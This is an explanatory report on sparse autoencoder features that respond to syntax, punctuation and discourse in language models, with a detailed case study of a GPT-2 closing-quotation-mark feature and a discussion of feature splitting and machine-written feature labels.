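# Features in language models that respond to syntax and discourse structure

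## What features are and what makes one syntactic

A feature is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers extract by training a second, much simpler network on that activity. The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder, which researchers have applied widely to language models since 2023. Each feature has a strength at every word or punctuation mark the model reads. Some features are strong throughout passages on one topic, such as physics. Many others respond to the form of the text, such as a closing quotation mark, a plural subject, or the end of a clause. Others respond to a form only in one setting, for example to quotation marks in political text. Researchers still disagree about how closely a sparse autoencoder's features match the parts that a model actually uses.

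### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, which every later layer reads. "Activation" can mean either the vector at one token at one point in this process or the strength of a single feature at a token.

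*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates attention with the sentence "We were sitting on the river bank". At "bank", attention draws heavily on "river", and the vector there comes to carry the word's geographical meaning. Information in these models flows only from left to right, so at an opening quotation mark the model has no access to the words inside the quotation. A feature at that token can reflect only the text so far or a prediction about what follows.

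Where researchers take the activation also matters. The residual stream holds information from all earlier layers, while the output of an attention or MLP step shows what that one component contributes. A plural-subject feature in the residual stream could therefore come from any earlier layer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses this difference between the residual stream and component outputs.

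### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one entry of the vector inside an MLP. Searching for a comma detector one neuron at a time often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

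Superposition is the usual explanation for why one neuron can take part in several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied it in small networks trained on synthetic data. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, suppose three features are directions in a plane, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. An activation of strength 1 along one of them has a projection of −0.5 on each of the other two. A ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, removes that interference. Two dimensions can thus hold three features, provided that only one is active at a time. When two are active together, each has a projection of 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition suits language because most features are absent from most tokens. However, the neurons, here the two axes of the plane, no longer line up with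 the features, and at least one axis has to take part in several of them.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, enough for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) suggest in *Sparse but Wrong* that the activation at the token "Canada", for example, might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". On this view, grammatical information and facts about the world are added together in the same vector.

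Superposition may not be the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without it. Suppose that a text can be in one of four equally likely states, each followed by a different next token, and that the model has a single on/off neuron to distinguish them. If the neuron fires on one state only, the model gets that state right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two of the states, the model always guesses between two tokens, but the average loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions.

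Recent evidence also suggests that neurons are more usable than this history implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons form as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders do. This weakens the case for abandoning neurons, but it does not show that any particular neuron responds only to commas.

### The sparse autoencoder

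A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = b_d + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

The matrix W_e has one row for each feature, and that row determines which activations switch the feature on. The encoder subtracts a baseline vector, b_d, and the decoder adds it back. The vector b_e holds one number per feature; a negative number keeps the feature off until the input is strong enough. Each d is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations, and together these vectors make up the dictionary.

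There are usually many more directions than dimensions, so the same activation has many possible decompositions. The training loss has to single one out. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The squared error favors accurate reconstructions. The L1 penalty is the sum of the feature strengths, which are never negative, and it favors decompositions with little total strength. λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. No term in the loss concerns grammar or meaning. If a feature for plural nouns appears, it is because its direction helps reconstruct activations with little total strength, and a person or another model has to work out afterwards what the feature responds to.

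Researchers would ideally penalise the number of active features, known as L0, and L1 is a convenient stand-in for it. The substitute has a side effect. Take a single feature whose true strength is a. The strength z that minimises (a − z)² + λz is a − λ/2, so every active feature comes out too weak. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty at all:

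f(x) = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

The loss is then the squared error alone. A variant called BatchTopK shares the budget of active features across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than others.

Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, but even that dictionary misses a good deal. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Failing to find a feature for a grammatical distinction is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the distinction.

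Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, like Gao and colleagues, call the learned units "latents" and reserve "feature" for a concept that a person can recognise. In this report, "feature" means the learned direction, whether or not anyone can interpret it, and "property" means a trait of the text.

### A worked example with quotation marks

In a model whose activations have only two dimensions, the direction d₁ = (1, 0) might represent "quotation mark" and d₂ = (0, 1) "political text". If the activation at a quotation mark in a political speech is (3, 4), a dictionary with these two directions reconstructs it exactly as 3·d₁ + 4·d₂, with an L1 penalty of 3 + 4 = 7.

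We can add a third direction, d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), for "quotation mark in political text". It also has length 1, and 5·d₃ = (3, 4), so the reconstruction is again exact, but the L1 penalty is only 5. Since the squared error is zero either way, the loss is lower with the joint feature. In general, two perpendicular features with positive strengths a and b have a penalty of a + b. By the Pythagorean theorem, a single joint feature that replaces them has a penalty of √(a² + b²), which is always smaller.

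A ReLU encoder can produce this split. With b_d at zero, one that works is:

- f₁(x) = ReLU(x₁ − ¾·x₂)
- f₂(x) = ReLU(x₂ − 4/3·x₁)
- f₃(x) = ReLU(5/3·x₁ + 5/4·x₂ − 5)

| Text at the token | Activation | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark, other topic | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary word, political text | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Quotation mark, political text | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

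The threshold of −5 makes f₃ work like a logical "and", while the negative weights in f₁ and f₂ switch those features off when both properties are present. As a result, f₁ responds to quotation marks everywhere except in political text. The model still detects quotation marks there through f₃, but someone who looked only at f₁ might conclude that it does not. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive feature does not show that the information is missing.

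The argument behind the example comes from Till (2024), *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. Till added that a dictionary has limited room. If two properties often occur together and a third is rare, training may use a direction for the common pair and leave the rare property out. A larger dictionary does not necessarily help, because properties can combine in many proportions and each common proportion can take up its own direction. In the example, the activation (4, 3) has the wrong proportions for d₃ alone, but 1.75·d₁ + 3.75·d₃ rebuilds it with a penalty of 5.5, still below 7.

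Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea on synthetic data in which every example paired one of two properties with one of two others, like a colour with a shape. They suggest that a word's meaning and its position inside quotation marks may form such a pair in real text. The autoencoders mostly learned directions for the pairs. Directions for the individual properties appeared more often when 75% of the examples contained a single property, but not reliably.

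A reader objected that the two properties always had equal strength in the first dataset, so every data point lay on a diagonal and the pairs were the natural way to describe the data. Anders accepted the criticism. The team also expected the effect to weaken with more properties in each set, since any given pair would then be rarer. The experiment still shows that the loss can produce joint features in a tiny setting, but not how often it does so in a language model.

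The problem remains without the L1 penalty. A TopK encoder with a budget of one feature per token can reconstruct (3, 4) exactly with 5·d₃, but the best it can do with the separate directions is 4·d₂, which has a squared error of 9. With a budget of two, both solutions are exact. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same dependence on the budget in BatchTopK autoencoders trained on synthetic data with known features. When the data had five features, two of them active on average, a budget of 2 recovered all five. With a budget of 1.8, four of the learned directions absorbed part of the fifth feature, with which they tended to co-occur, even though training had started from the correct solution. In a larger test, where about 11 of 50 features were active, an autoencoder with a budget of 5 learned worse features but had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the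 same budget. From further tests on two real language models, they conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too small a budget. If so, joint features are probably common in published dictionaries, and separate evidence is needed to show whether a given one is also a unit of the model.

### Token features, context features and token-in-context features

"Quotation mark in political text" belongs to a type that turns up constantly in real dictionaries. Three definitions help to place it.

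A token feature is active on one token wherever it occurs. Bricken and colleagues found many of these features in their smallest dictionaries. One such feature is active on the token "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern".

A context feature is active on many different tokens within one kind of text. Examples include features that respond to DNA sequences and to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Another responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

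A token-in-context feature is active on a particular token only in a particular kind of text. Bricken and colleagues describe one for "the" in mathematics and one for the character "<" in HTML, the code of web pages. One of their larger dictionaries had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different setting.

The boundaries between features depend on the size of the dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues increased the dictionary from 512 features to 4,096, one base64 feature became three, which they call feature splitting. The narrower features also make different next words more likely. The broad feature for "the" in mathematics raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

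These predictions complicate the definitions. The feature for "the" in mathematics also activates, less strongly, on "special" and "this", which have little in common with "the" except that a noun tends to follow. Bricken and colleagues therefore also describe it as a feature that predicts noun phrases in mathematical text. The feature fits both descriptions, although the first is about a token and a topic and the second is about grammar.

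### Three meanings of "syntactic"

Papers on sparse autoencoders use "syntactic" for at least three things that a linguist would keep apart. The word can refer to a surface mark, such as a comma or a dash. It can refer to a place in the structure of a sentence, such as the plural subject or the end of a clause. It sometimes also covers a discourse function, meaning the job a stretch of text does in relation to the text around it, such as reporting someone's speech or drawing a contrast. One short sentence contains all three:

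"The critics of the bill were wrong," she said, "but they won."

| Token | Surface mark | Place in structure | Discourse function |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quotation mark | Opening quotation mark | Start of a clause | Start of reported speech |
| "critics" | None | Plural subject of "were" | Part of the reported speech |
| Comma after "wrong" | Comma | End of a clause | End of the first stretch of reported speech |
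| "but" | None | Conjunction before a clause | Contrast |

(The table treats each mark as its own token. Some models merge a comma and the quotation mark after it into one.)

The comma after "wrong" has a property of each kind, so a feature active there could be responding to any of them. Other examples separate the three properties. "Red, white and blue" has a comma but no clause end. "The critics were wrong and she said so" has a clause end after "wrong" but no comma there. "She said that the critics were wrong" reports speech without quotation marks.

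Features for surface marks such as punctuation are the easiest to find. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) groups features by the similarity of their written explanations and shows one cluster of punctuation features. One feature in it activates on periods and ellipses at the ends of sentences, another on a wider range of sentence boundaries, and others on dashes and list markers. Even these features can be hard to classify, since a feature for "periods at the ends of sentences" might respond to the dot or to the boundary. Checking whether it also activates on the dots in "Dr." and "3.14", which don't end sentences, would help distinguish the two.

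For places in structure, Solinsky and Pakhomov look for three features in Pythia-70M, a small open model: "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the plural subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". The example sentence shows why one feature would not be enough. The plural subject is "critics", but the model has to predict "were" from its activation at "bill", a singular noun, so information about number has to get from "critics" to "bill". At "bill", a feature for plural nouns should be off and a feature that predicts a plural verb should be on.

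A syntactic feature should track the same grammatical contrast when suitable words are substituted, a requirement set out by Lamsiyah and colleagues. For example, a feature for plural subjects should still respond when "critics" is replaced with "senators" or "dogs". By that standard, some units that papers describe as syntactic are hybrids of grammatical role and word identity. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares learned features with pairs of a position and a word, such as "actor" as subject or "see" as verb. These pairs resemble token-in-context features, except that the context is a grammatical position instead of a topic. Ordinary TopK autoencoders matched the pairs less well than autoencoders trained with the pairs as labels. This is unsurprising, but it shows that a dictionary need not divide sentences the way a grammarian would.

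Discourse features seem to appear in deeper layers than features for punctuation and syntax. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes English-specific features for punctuation, function words and word parts in layers 0 and 2, and for phrases and clauses in layers 4 and 8. By layer 15, it describes features for lists, discourse structure and the flow of dialogue. This ordering is plausible, but it rests on written interpretations of the features, not on tests that distinguish a response to commas from a response to the ends of clauses.

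Another way to define "syntactic" is by duration. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) calls a feature semantic if it stays active over many tokens, like "discussion of plant biology", and syntactic if it is active only briefly, like "plural noun" or "capitalized first word". The paper criticizes ordinary autoencoders for recovering mostly syntactic features. Its version reserves a fifth of the features for semantic content and adds a loss term that favours similar values for those features at neighbouring tokens. The remaining features then group tokens more by part of speech than by topic.

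The definition suits part of speech, which changes from word to word, but it suits reported speech badly. A quotation can run for several sentences, and a feature that stays on throughout would count as semantic even if it responded only to the quotation marks at either end. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises another difficulty. Its method learns a separate timescale for each feature, and the fast-changing features are more active at nouns, while the slow ones are more active at punctuation and conjunctions. Machine-written explanations of the slow features suggest that they capture broad topics. A feature that is often active at commas may therefore carry information about the passage's topic and have little to do with commas.

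## Quotation-mark features seen through the passages that activate them

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually begin by reading passages that activate it. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes records of features from open language models, lists many such passages for feature 5-res-jb/19425 of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. In the feature's name, 5 is the layer, "res" stands for the residual stream, "jb" stands for Joseph Bloom, who trained the dictionary, and 19425 is the feature's number in that dictionary.

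The feature has two labels in the record, "phrases or sentences enclosed by quotation marks" and "quoted speech or dialogue". Both are too broad, because in all 57 passages the feature is active on a closing quotation mark, and in 54 of them the sentence continues after the quotation.

### How to read a record

Each passage in a record has one active token, with a number for the feature's strength there. For 19425, the strengths range from 3.50 to 34.31, with twenty passages above 30 and the other 37 spread below that. Both groups matter because many neurons, as Bricken and colleagues noticed, seem to respond to a single thing in their strongest examples but respond to several things in weaker ones. When they scored their own features by hand, they divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each one. Their feature for Arabic script has a mild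 form of the same problem. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens where that feature was stronger than 5, but only 25% of the tokens where it was barely active.

Feature 19425 has a density of 0.100%, meaning it is active on one token in a thousand. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, treats a density above one in a hundred as a warning sign, because features that common are usually hard to interpret. In a healthy dictionary, most features have densities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, so 19425 is fairly common but not suspiciously so.

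Density also helps estimate how much a list of passages leaves out. For a similar feature one layer later, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. If it used the same amount of text for 19425, the feature was active about 3,100 times, and the 57 passages are less than 2% of those cases.

The output weights show which next tokens a feature makes more or less likely. To compute them, one multiplies the feature's direction d by the matrix W_U, which the model uses at the very end to turn the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

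w = W_U · d

A record lists the ten highest and the ten lowest entries of w. The calculation treats the feature as if it went straight to the output, so it skips seven layers for a feature that enters layer 5 of GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers are numbered from 0. *Query Lens* (2026) makes this objection to output weights in general. It adds the indirect effects that arise when later parts of the model process the feature, and finds coherent sets of tokens for some features that had looked uninterpretable.

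The ten tokens with the highest output weights for feature 19425 match the text only loosely. A few make sense after a quotation, such as "sic", "remark" and an opening square bracket followed by a quotation mark. "Donnell" and "Brien" are also among the ten, presumably because the apostrophe in "O'Donnell" is the same character as a single quotation mark. But the word that most often follows the active mark is "and", which comes next in 11 of the 57 passages and is not one of the ten. The highest weights mark the tokens that the feature promotes most strongly, which need not be the ones that usually come next.

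### The closing marks that activate 19425

The following passages from the record cover most of the range.

| Strength | End of the quotation | Next words |
|---|---|---|
| 34.31 | less fearful of primary challenges | being boosted by Breitbart Media |
| 34.27 | just about every aspect | of college |
| 31.80 | more determined and inspired than ever | after defeating Republican rival Mitt Romney |
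| 30.75 | mortgages and securities backed by them | as described by The Wall Street Journal |
| 22.42 | dragged round tiger enclosure | (end of line) |
| 20.54 | game for PC and PlayStation 4 | earlier this month |
| 13.16 | grotesque inequality | in America |
| 13.00 | long way | on landing |
| 7.85 | The Restaurant at the End of the Universe | doesn't have a clear ending |
| 5.39 | bizarre | allegations |
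| 3.50 | individual mandate | in Obamacare |

Three passages count against the obvious rule that the feature detects a closing quotation mark after which the sentence continues. In each, a single quotation mark ends a line that looks like a headline or a summary, and the next words start a new paragraph. The activations in these passages are not weak, with strengths between 19 and 22.

A deeper problem with the rule is that the model reads only from left to right, so the continuation of the sentence cannot activate the feature. Something earlier in the text must signal that the sentence will continue.

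A likely signal is how GPT-2 tokenizes quotation marks. Its vocabulary has single tokens for many combinations of a quotation mark with other punctuation, such as `",` and `".` and `.",`. A typical American news quotation ends with a comma or full stop inside the marks, and GPT-2 reads that punctuation and the closing mark as one token. A closing mark that forms its own token therefore usually means that the quotation ended in the middle of the writer's own sentence. All 57 active tokens are closing marks that form their own tokens: 49 double quotation marks, seven single ones, and one pair of apostrophes used as a double mark. This version of the rule also covers the three headline-like lines, which have no full stop.

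The token alone is not enough to activate the feature, though. A quotation mark that opens a paragraph is the same token as a lone closing mark. News articles contain many paragraphs that begin this way, yet none of the 57 active tokens is an opening mark. The feature seems to activate only on a lone mark when a quotation is already open, so the model must have kept track of the opening.

Hu, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News*, distinguish direct quotations, which reproduce a speaker's full sentence, from mixed quotations, which set a few of the speaker's words inside the reporter's sentence, as in a report that a man would serve for 99 cents "because I'm a grocer." The passages for 19425 are nearly all mixed quotations, although direct quotations are probably more common in news. When Hu and colleagues removed titles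 and mixed quotations from 19.2 million quotations from US politicians, 76.2% remained. A direct quotation generally closes with punctuation inside the marks, so a merged token tends to go with direct quotation and a lone mark with mixed quotation. Reading passages therefore can't show whether the feature responds to the token or to the kind of quotation. One would have to find mixed quotations that end in a merged token, as the grocer example does, and check whether the feature is active there.

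The feature tends to activate more strongly when the quotation is longer. The record includes only about eight tokens before the mark that activates the feature. In 17 of the 20 strongest passages, the opening mark comes before those tokens, so the quotation is at least that long. In the other three, the quotation has six or seven words. Seven of the nine passages with activations below 10 have quotations of one or two words.

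The remaining two of those nine are book titles, and they show that strength doesn't depend only on length. *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* has eight words and a strength of only 7.85, about a quarter of what the feature reaches on a spoken phrase of six words. The short quotations also vary more than their length would predict. "Too reliant" (16.79) and "sorely deficient" (14.40) are both somebody's judgement. Weaker examples such as "maidan technology", "group harassment" and "individual mandate" are names for things, which the writer puts in quotation marks without quoting anyone in particular. This pattern has exceptions too, such as "bizarre", which has a strength of only 5.39 although the article attributes the description to a speaker.

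The feature doesn't require speech either. One passage at 25.65 ends in a page reference to a work of 1896, and another at 24.50, about "lewd, licentious or indecent intent", reads like a statute. Feature 19425 is best described as marking the point where a writer's sentence resumes after someone else's words, with stronger activation after longer quotations. The three headline-like lines don't fit this description, since no sentence resumes after them.

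Someone who read only the 20 strongest passages would have missed the titles, names and headlines, and might have described the feature as "end of a clause of quoted speech". Bloom warns in his post that records built on the strongest examples can be very misleading. Even the full list contains no activations below 3.50, a tenth of the maximum, and Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature was least reliable at weak activations.

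### Politics in the passages and in the corpus

By a rough count, between 20 and 30 of the 57 passages in this record concern politics, government or foreign policy, so a reader looking for "quotation marks in political text" would find many examples. These passages mention Donald Trump, Mitt Romney, Bernie Sanders, North Korea, Iraq, the Labour party and Obamacare. The others concern mortgages, college, air traffic, a tiger attack, a PlayStation 4 game, music and other subjects.

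The activation strengths give little support to the idea that this feature responds to politics. The strongest passage is about primary elections, but the second-strongest, only 0.04 lower, is about college, and the two weakest are both about US politics. Among the two-word quotations, "grotesque inequality", from a political message, has a strength of 13.16, compared with 13.00 for "long way", about a landing, and 12.12 for "really dark", about music. These comparisons are not controlled, because the quoted words differ along with the topic. A controlled test would change the topic and keep the sentence and its quotation marks the same. Still, if politics had a large effect on this feature, it would probably show in the list.

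The text that the passages come from at least partly explains why so many of them are political. The records for Bloom's dictionaries draw on OpenWebText, an open copy of the web pages that OpenAI collected to train GPT-2. Hugging Face's dataset card lists 8,013,769 documents in it, and *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) reports 8.7 billion words for a slightly larger version. To be included, a page needed a link on Reddit with a score of at least 3. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which examined where the pages came from, notes that the source is often a news website. The original collection used links up to December 2017, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, so the Trump campaign and the North Korean missile crisis were recent news at the time.

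News is also unusually rich in quotations. Quotebank, the collection that Hu and colleagues used, has over 235 million distinct quotations from 196 million English news articles. A feature for quotation marks of any kind would therefore activate on a lot of news, and much of the news from these years is about politics.

Showing that a feature favours political text requires a baseline. If p is the share of the feature's active tokens that come from political articles, and q is the same share for all lone closing quotation marks in OpenWebText, then the ratio p/q measures how over-represented political text is among the feature's activations. With p at 45%, the ratio is 1 if q is also 45%, which means the feature has no preference, and 5 if q is 9%. The passages allow a rough estimate of p but not of q. The share of political pages in the corpus would be a poor substitute for q, since political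 articles probably contain more quotations than, say, recipes.

A corpus can shape the features as well as the passages used to illustrate them. GPT-2 learned from the collection that OpenWebText copies, Bloom trained the dictionary on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, and Neuronpedia took the passages from it. Bricken and colleagues used a different collection, the Pile, and found a feature for "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE that appears in citations. The feature is active on 0.02% of tokens. It would help little in modeling ordinary conversation, but the Pile contains a lot of scientific writing.

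Even if the topic has no effect on feature 19425, the model may well represent it at the same token. On average, about 44 features in Bloom's layer 5 dictionary are active per token, and another of them might respond to politics. "Quotation mark in political text" would then be represented by two active features rather than one joint feature. A list of passages for a single feature does not show which other features were active.

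The passages that activate a feature also do not show where it is off. A reader of the record can judge whether the feature is specific, meaning that a lone closing mark is present whenever the feature is active. The reader cannot judge whether it is sensitive, meaning that it is active whenever such a mark is present, because the record has no examples of marks the feature missed. Bricken and colleagues found such misses in random Arabic text. Their main feature for Arabic script was off at five examples of "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another feature was on in exactly those places.

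### Features without passages

Several other quotation-mark features look at least as promising as 19425, but the stored copies of their records show the notice "No Known Activations" where the activating passages should be. The features do activate, since each record gives a density above zero. Without the passages, though, there is much less evidence about them, only their labels and output weights.

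| Feature | Tokens it makes more likely | Density |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 7-res-jb/15006 | Congressman, Secretary, NPR, Senator | 0.451% |
| GPT-2 small, 1-res-jb/13603 | `!'"`, `?'"`, `,'"` | 0.009% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, layer 20, 8607 | I, If, This, The, We | 0.092% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, 23246 | absolutely, completely, very | 0.119% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 25, 4571 | No clear pattern | 4.499% |

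Feature 7-res-jb/15006 comes closest to combining quotation with politics. Besides politicians' titles, the tokens that Neuronpedia lists as made more likely by the feature include "GOODMAN" and "PRESIDENT", which resemble the names in capitals that introduce speakers in a transcript. Nearly all of the ten tokens it makes less likely contain a closing quotation mark. The feature may be active where a speaker's name is about to come and no quotation is ready to close, for example in an interview transcript, or in a news article just before "Senator" and a surname. Although 15006 and 19425 both have labels about quotes, 15006 lowers the probability of closing marks and does not detect them as 19425 does.

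Feature 1-res-jb/13603 raises the probability of tokens that close two quotations at once. A sentence such as "He shouted, 'Leave!'" ends with an exclamation mark, a single quotation mark and a double one, and GPT-2 has a single token for all three characters. Neuronpedia lists four tokens of this kind among the ten with the highest weights. The feature is rare, with a density less than a tenth of 19425's, as we'd expect if it responds to nested quotations. But the other tokens with high weights include fragments like "acebook" and "terday", and without passages that activate the feature, we can't tell whether it is active inside the nested quotation, at its opening mark, or somewhere else.

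The output weights of feature 8607 in Gemma-2-9b-it, one of Google's open models, suggest that it is related to the start of direct speech. The words it makes more likely have capital letters and no space in front of them, as tokens do directly after an opening quotation mark. One of its labels on Neuronpedia also describes the start of quoted speech. But the same words could begin a new line without a quotation, so a few passages that activate the feature would help distinguish the two explanations.

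Feature 23246, from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, has a label that mentions quotation marks, but according to Neuronpedia its highest output weights are for "absolutely", "completely", "very", "probably" and "almost". These words are in lower case and also have no space in front of them. "Absolutely" takes this form after an opening quotation mark when a reporter writes that a plan was "absolutely" wrong. Feature 8607 may therefore be active at the start of direct quotations and feature 23246 at the start of mixed ones. The two features come from different models, and this interpretation is only a guess from their output weights.

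Feature 4571 of Gemma-2-2B has the labels closest in wording to the running example. One lists quotation marks, apostrophes and hyphens "in what appears to be US election or political text", and the other is "Quotation marks". The feature belongs to a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. Neuronpedia lists the feature's density as 4.499%, or about one token in 22. The recorded passages come from the Pile. Only part of the Pile is political text, and only part of that text is marks and hyphens, so they could hardly account for that many tokens. The longer label must therefore describe a small portion of what the feature does. The feature's output weights don't clarify the rest, since the tokens they promote include a piece of a programming error message, words in Cyrillic script, and the French word for "Turkey".

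Labels can mislead in other ways. Feature 1-res-jb/1805 has the label "quotes from text", but Neuronpedia shows that it promotes the words "quote", "quotation" and "quoting", so it probably concerns the word rather than the punctuation mark. Feature 7-res-jb/23614 has one label about political figures and another about dialogue punctuation. On Neuronpedia, its weights favour an opening single quotation mark and capitalised words such as "Appears", "Bringing" and "Saying", which would fit headlines better than they fit either label.

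Counting records can also overstate the number of distinct features. The similar feature one layer after 19425, 6-res-jb/16262, has a density of 0.106%. Like 19425, it has "justifies", the ending "OTUS" and the same two combinations of punctuation among its highest weights, and "paren" and "kell" among its lowest. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared features in neighbouring layers and found that a considerable number pass from one layer to the next. If that applies to this pair, the two records describe the same signal as it travels along the residual stream. Comparing the two features' activations on the same text could confirm this.

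### Feature splitting and the many features for "the"

The idea that a dictionary might contain a separate quotation-mark feature for politics comes largely from feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 after finding a hundred or more features for "the". In a dictionary of 16,384 features, one "the" feature for abstract algebra and topology makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely to come next, and another for gravitation and field theory does the same for "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", which precede slightly different noun phrases. Features may merge as well as split as the dictionary grows, so those in successive dictionaries do not form a simple tree.

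Bricken and colleagues explained this by suggesting that a model may have many specific features in tight clusters, whose members have similar directions because they lead to similar predictions. A small dictionary would not have room for them all, so it would learn one direction for each cluster. In support, they note that features that look related have small angles between them. This remains a conjecture. Another possible explanation, set out earlier, is that a sparse autoencoder can lower its training loss by learning joint features that the model does not use as units.

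The split of the base64 feature into three shows how much effort it can take to interpret the results. Two of the three were fairly easy to identify, one for letters and one for digits. The digit feature made further digits unlikely, which seems odd for nearly random text. This happened because two digits in a row would have formed a single token, so the character after a one-digit token is not a digit. The third feature had no obvious rule. One of its strongest tokens turned out to be the code for six spaces, so Bricken and colleagues decoded its passages. They found stretches of ordinary text that could not be seen in the encoded strings and did not occur in the passages for the other two features.

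Two features in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B may be another case of splitting. They are numbers 22001 and 94454 in a dictionary of 131,072 features that Andy Arditi trained on the instruction-tuned version. Both come from layer 7, and the same language model labeled both "quotation marks". Neither stored record includes any passages that activate the feature.

Features 94454 and 22001 have different output weights. For 94454, Neuronpedia lists four kinds of opening quotation mark at the top, including the French one. For 22001, the top entries include "Republicans", "NC", "GM", "Settlement" and "Nuclear". This list is weak evidence that the dictionary has a separate feature for quotation marks in the news, because it may be little more than noise. The ten highest weights of 22001 are all 0.06 and the ten lowest are between −0.06 and −0.07, so no token stands out in either direction. Any ten words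 from a large vocabulary are also likely to include a few that sound like news.

To establish a split, one would record both features on the same large sample of text. The two halves of a split should be active on different quotation marks and together cover most of them, and the two sets of marks should differ in some describable way, such as by topic or by opening versus closing marks. One would also train a smaller dictionary on the same layer and look for a single feature that covers both sets. To link features in this way, Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of two features' activations on the tokens where one was active, repeated this for the tokens where the other was active, and kept the larger value. They counted the features as connected if that value was above about 0.4. If 22001 and 94454 were each strongly connected to the same feature in the smaller dictionary,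 splitting would be a reasonable description. If no such feature appeared, the two would more likely share a label because a labelling model writes "quotation marks" on little evidence.

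## Labels written by language models and how they are scored

A dictionary can hold more than a hundred thousand features, too many for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the published labels. In the usual procedure, a model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then uses only that description to predict where the feature is active in other text. The label's score measures how accurate those predictions are.

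In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed this procedure for neurons. They had GPT-4 label and score all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. In a summary of the same name, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. However, more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8.

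### From passages to a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens with << and >>, and listed the activation strengths of those tokens after each passage. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to describe the pattern concisely. By their estimate, labelling a million features this way costs about $200. The short passages limit how well the method works for discourse features, since a quotation can easily be longer than 32 tokens. Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to do badly on features that are active over long stretches.

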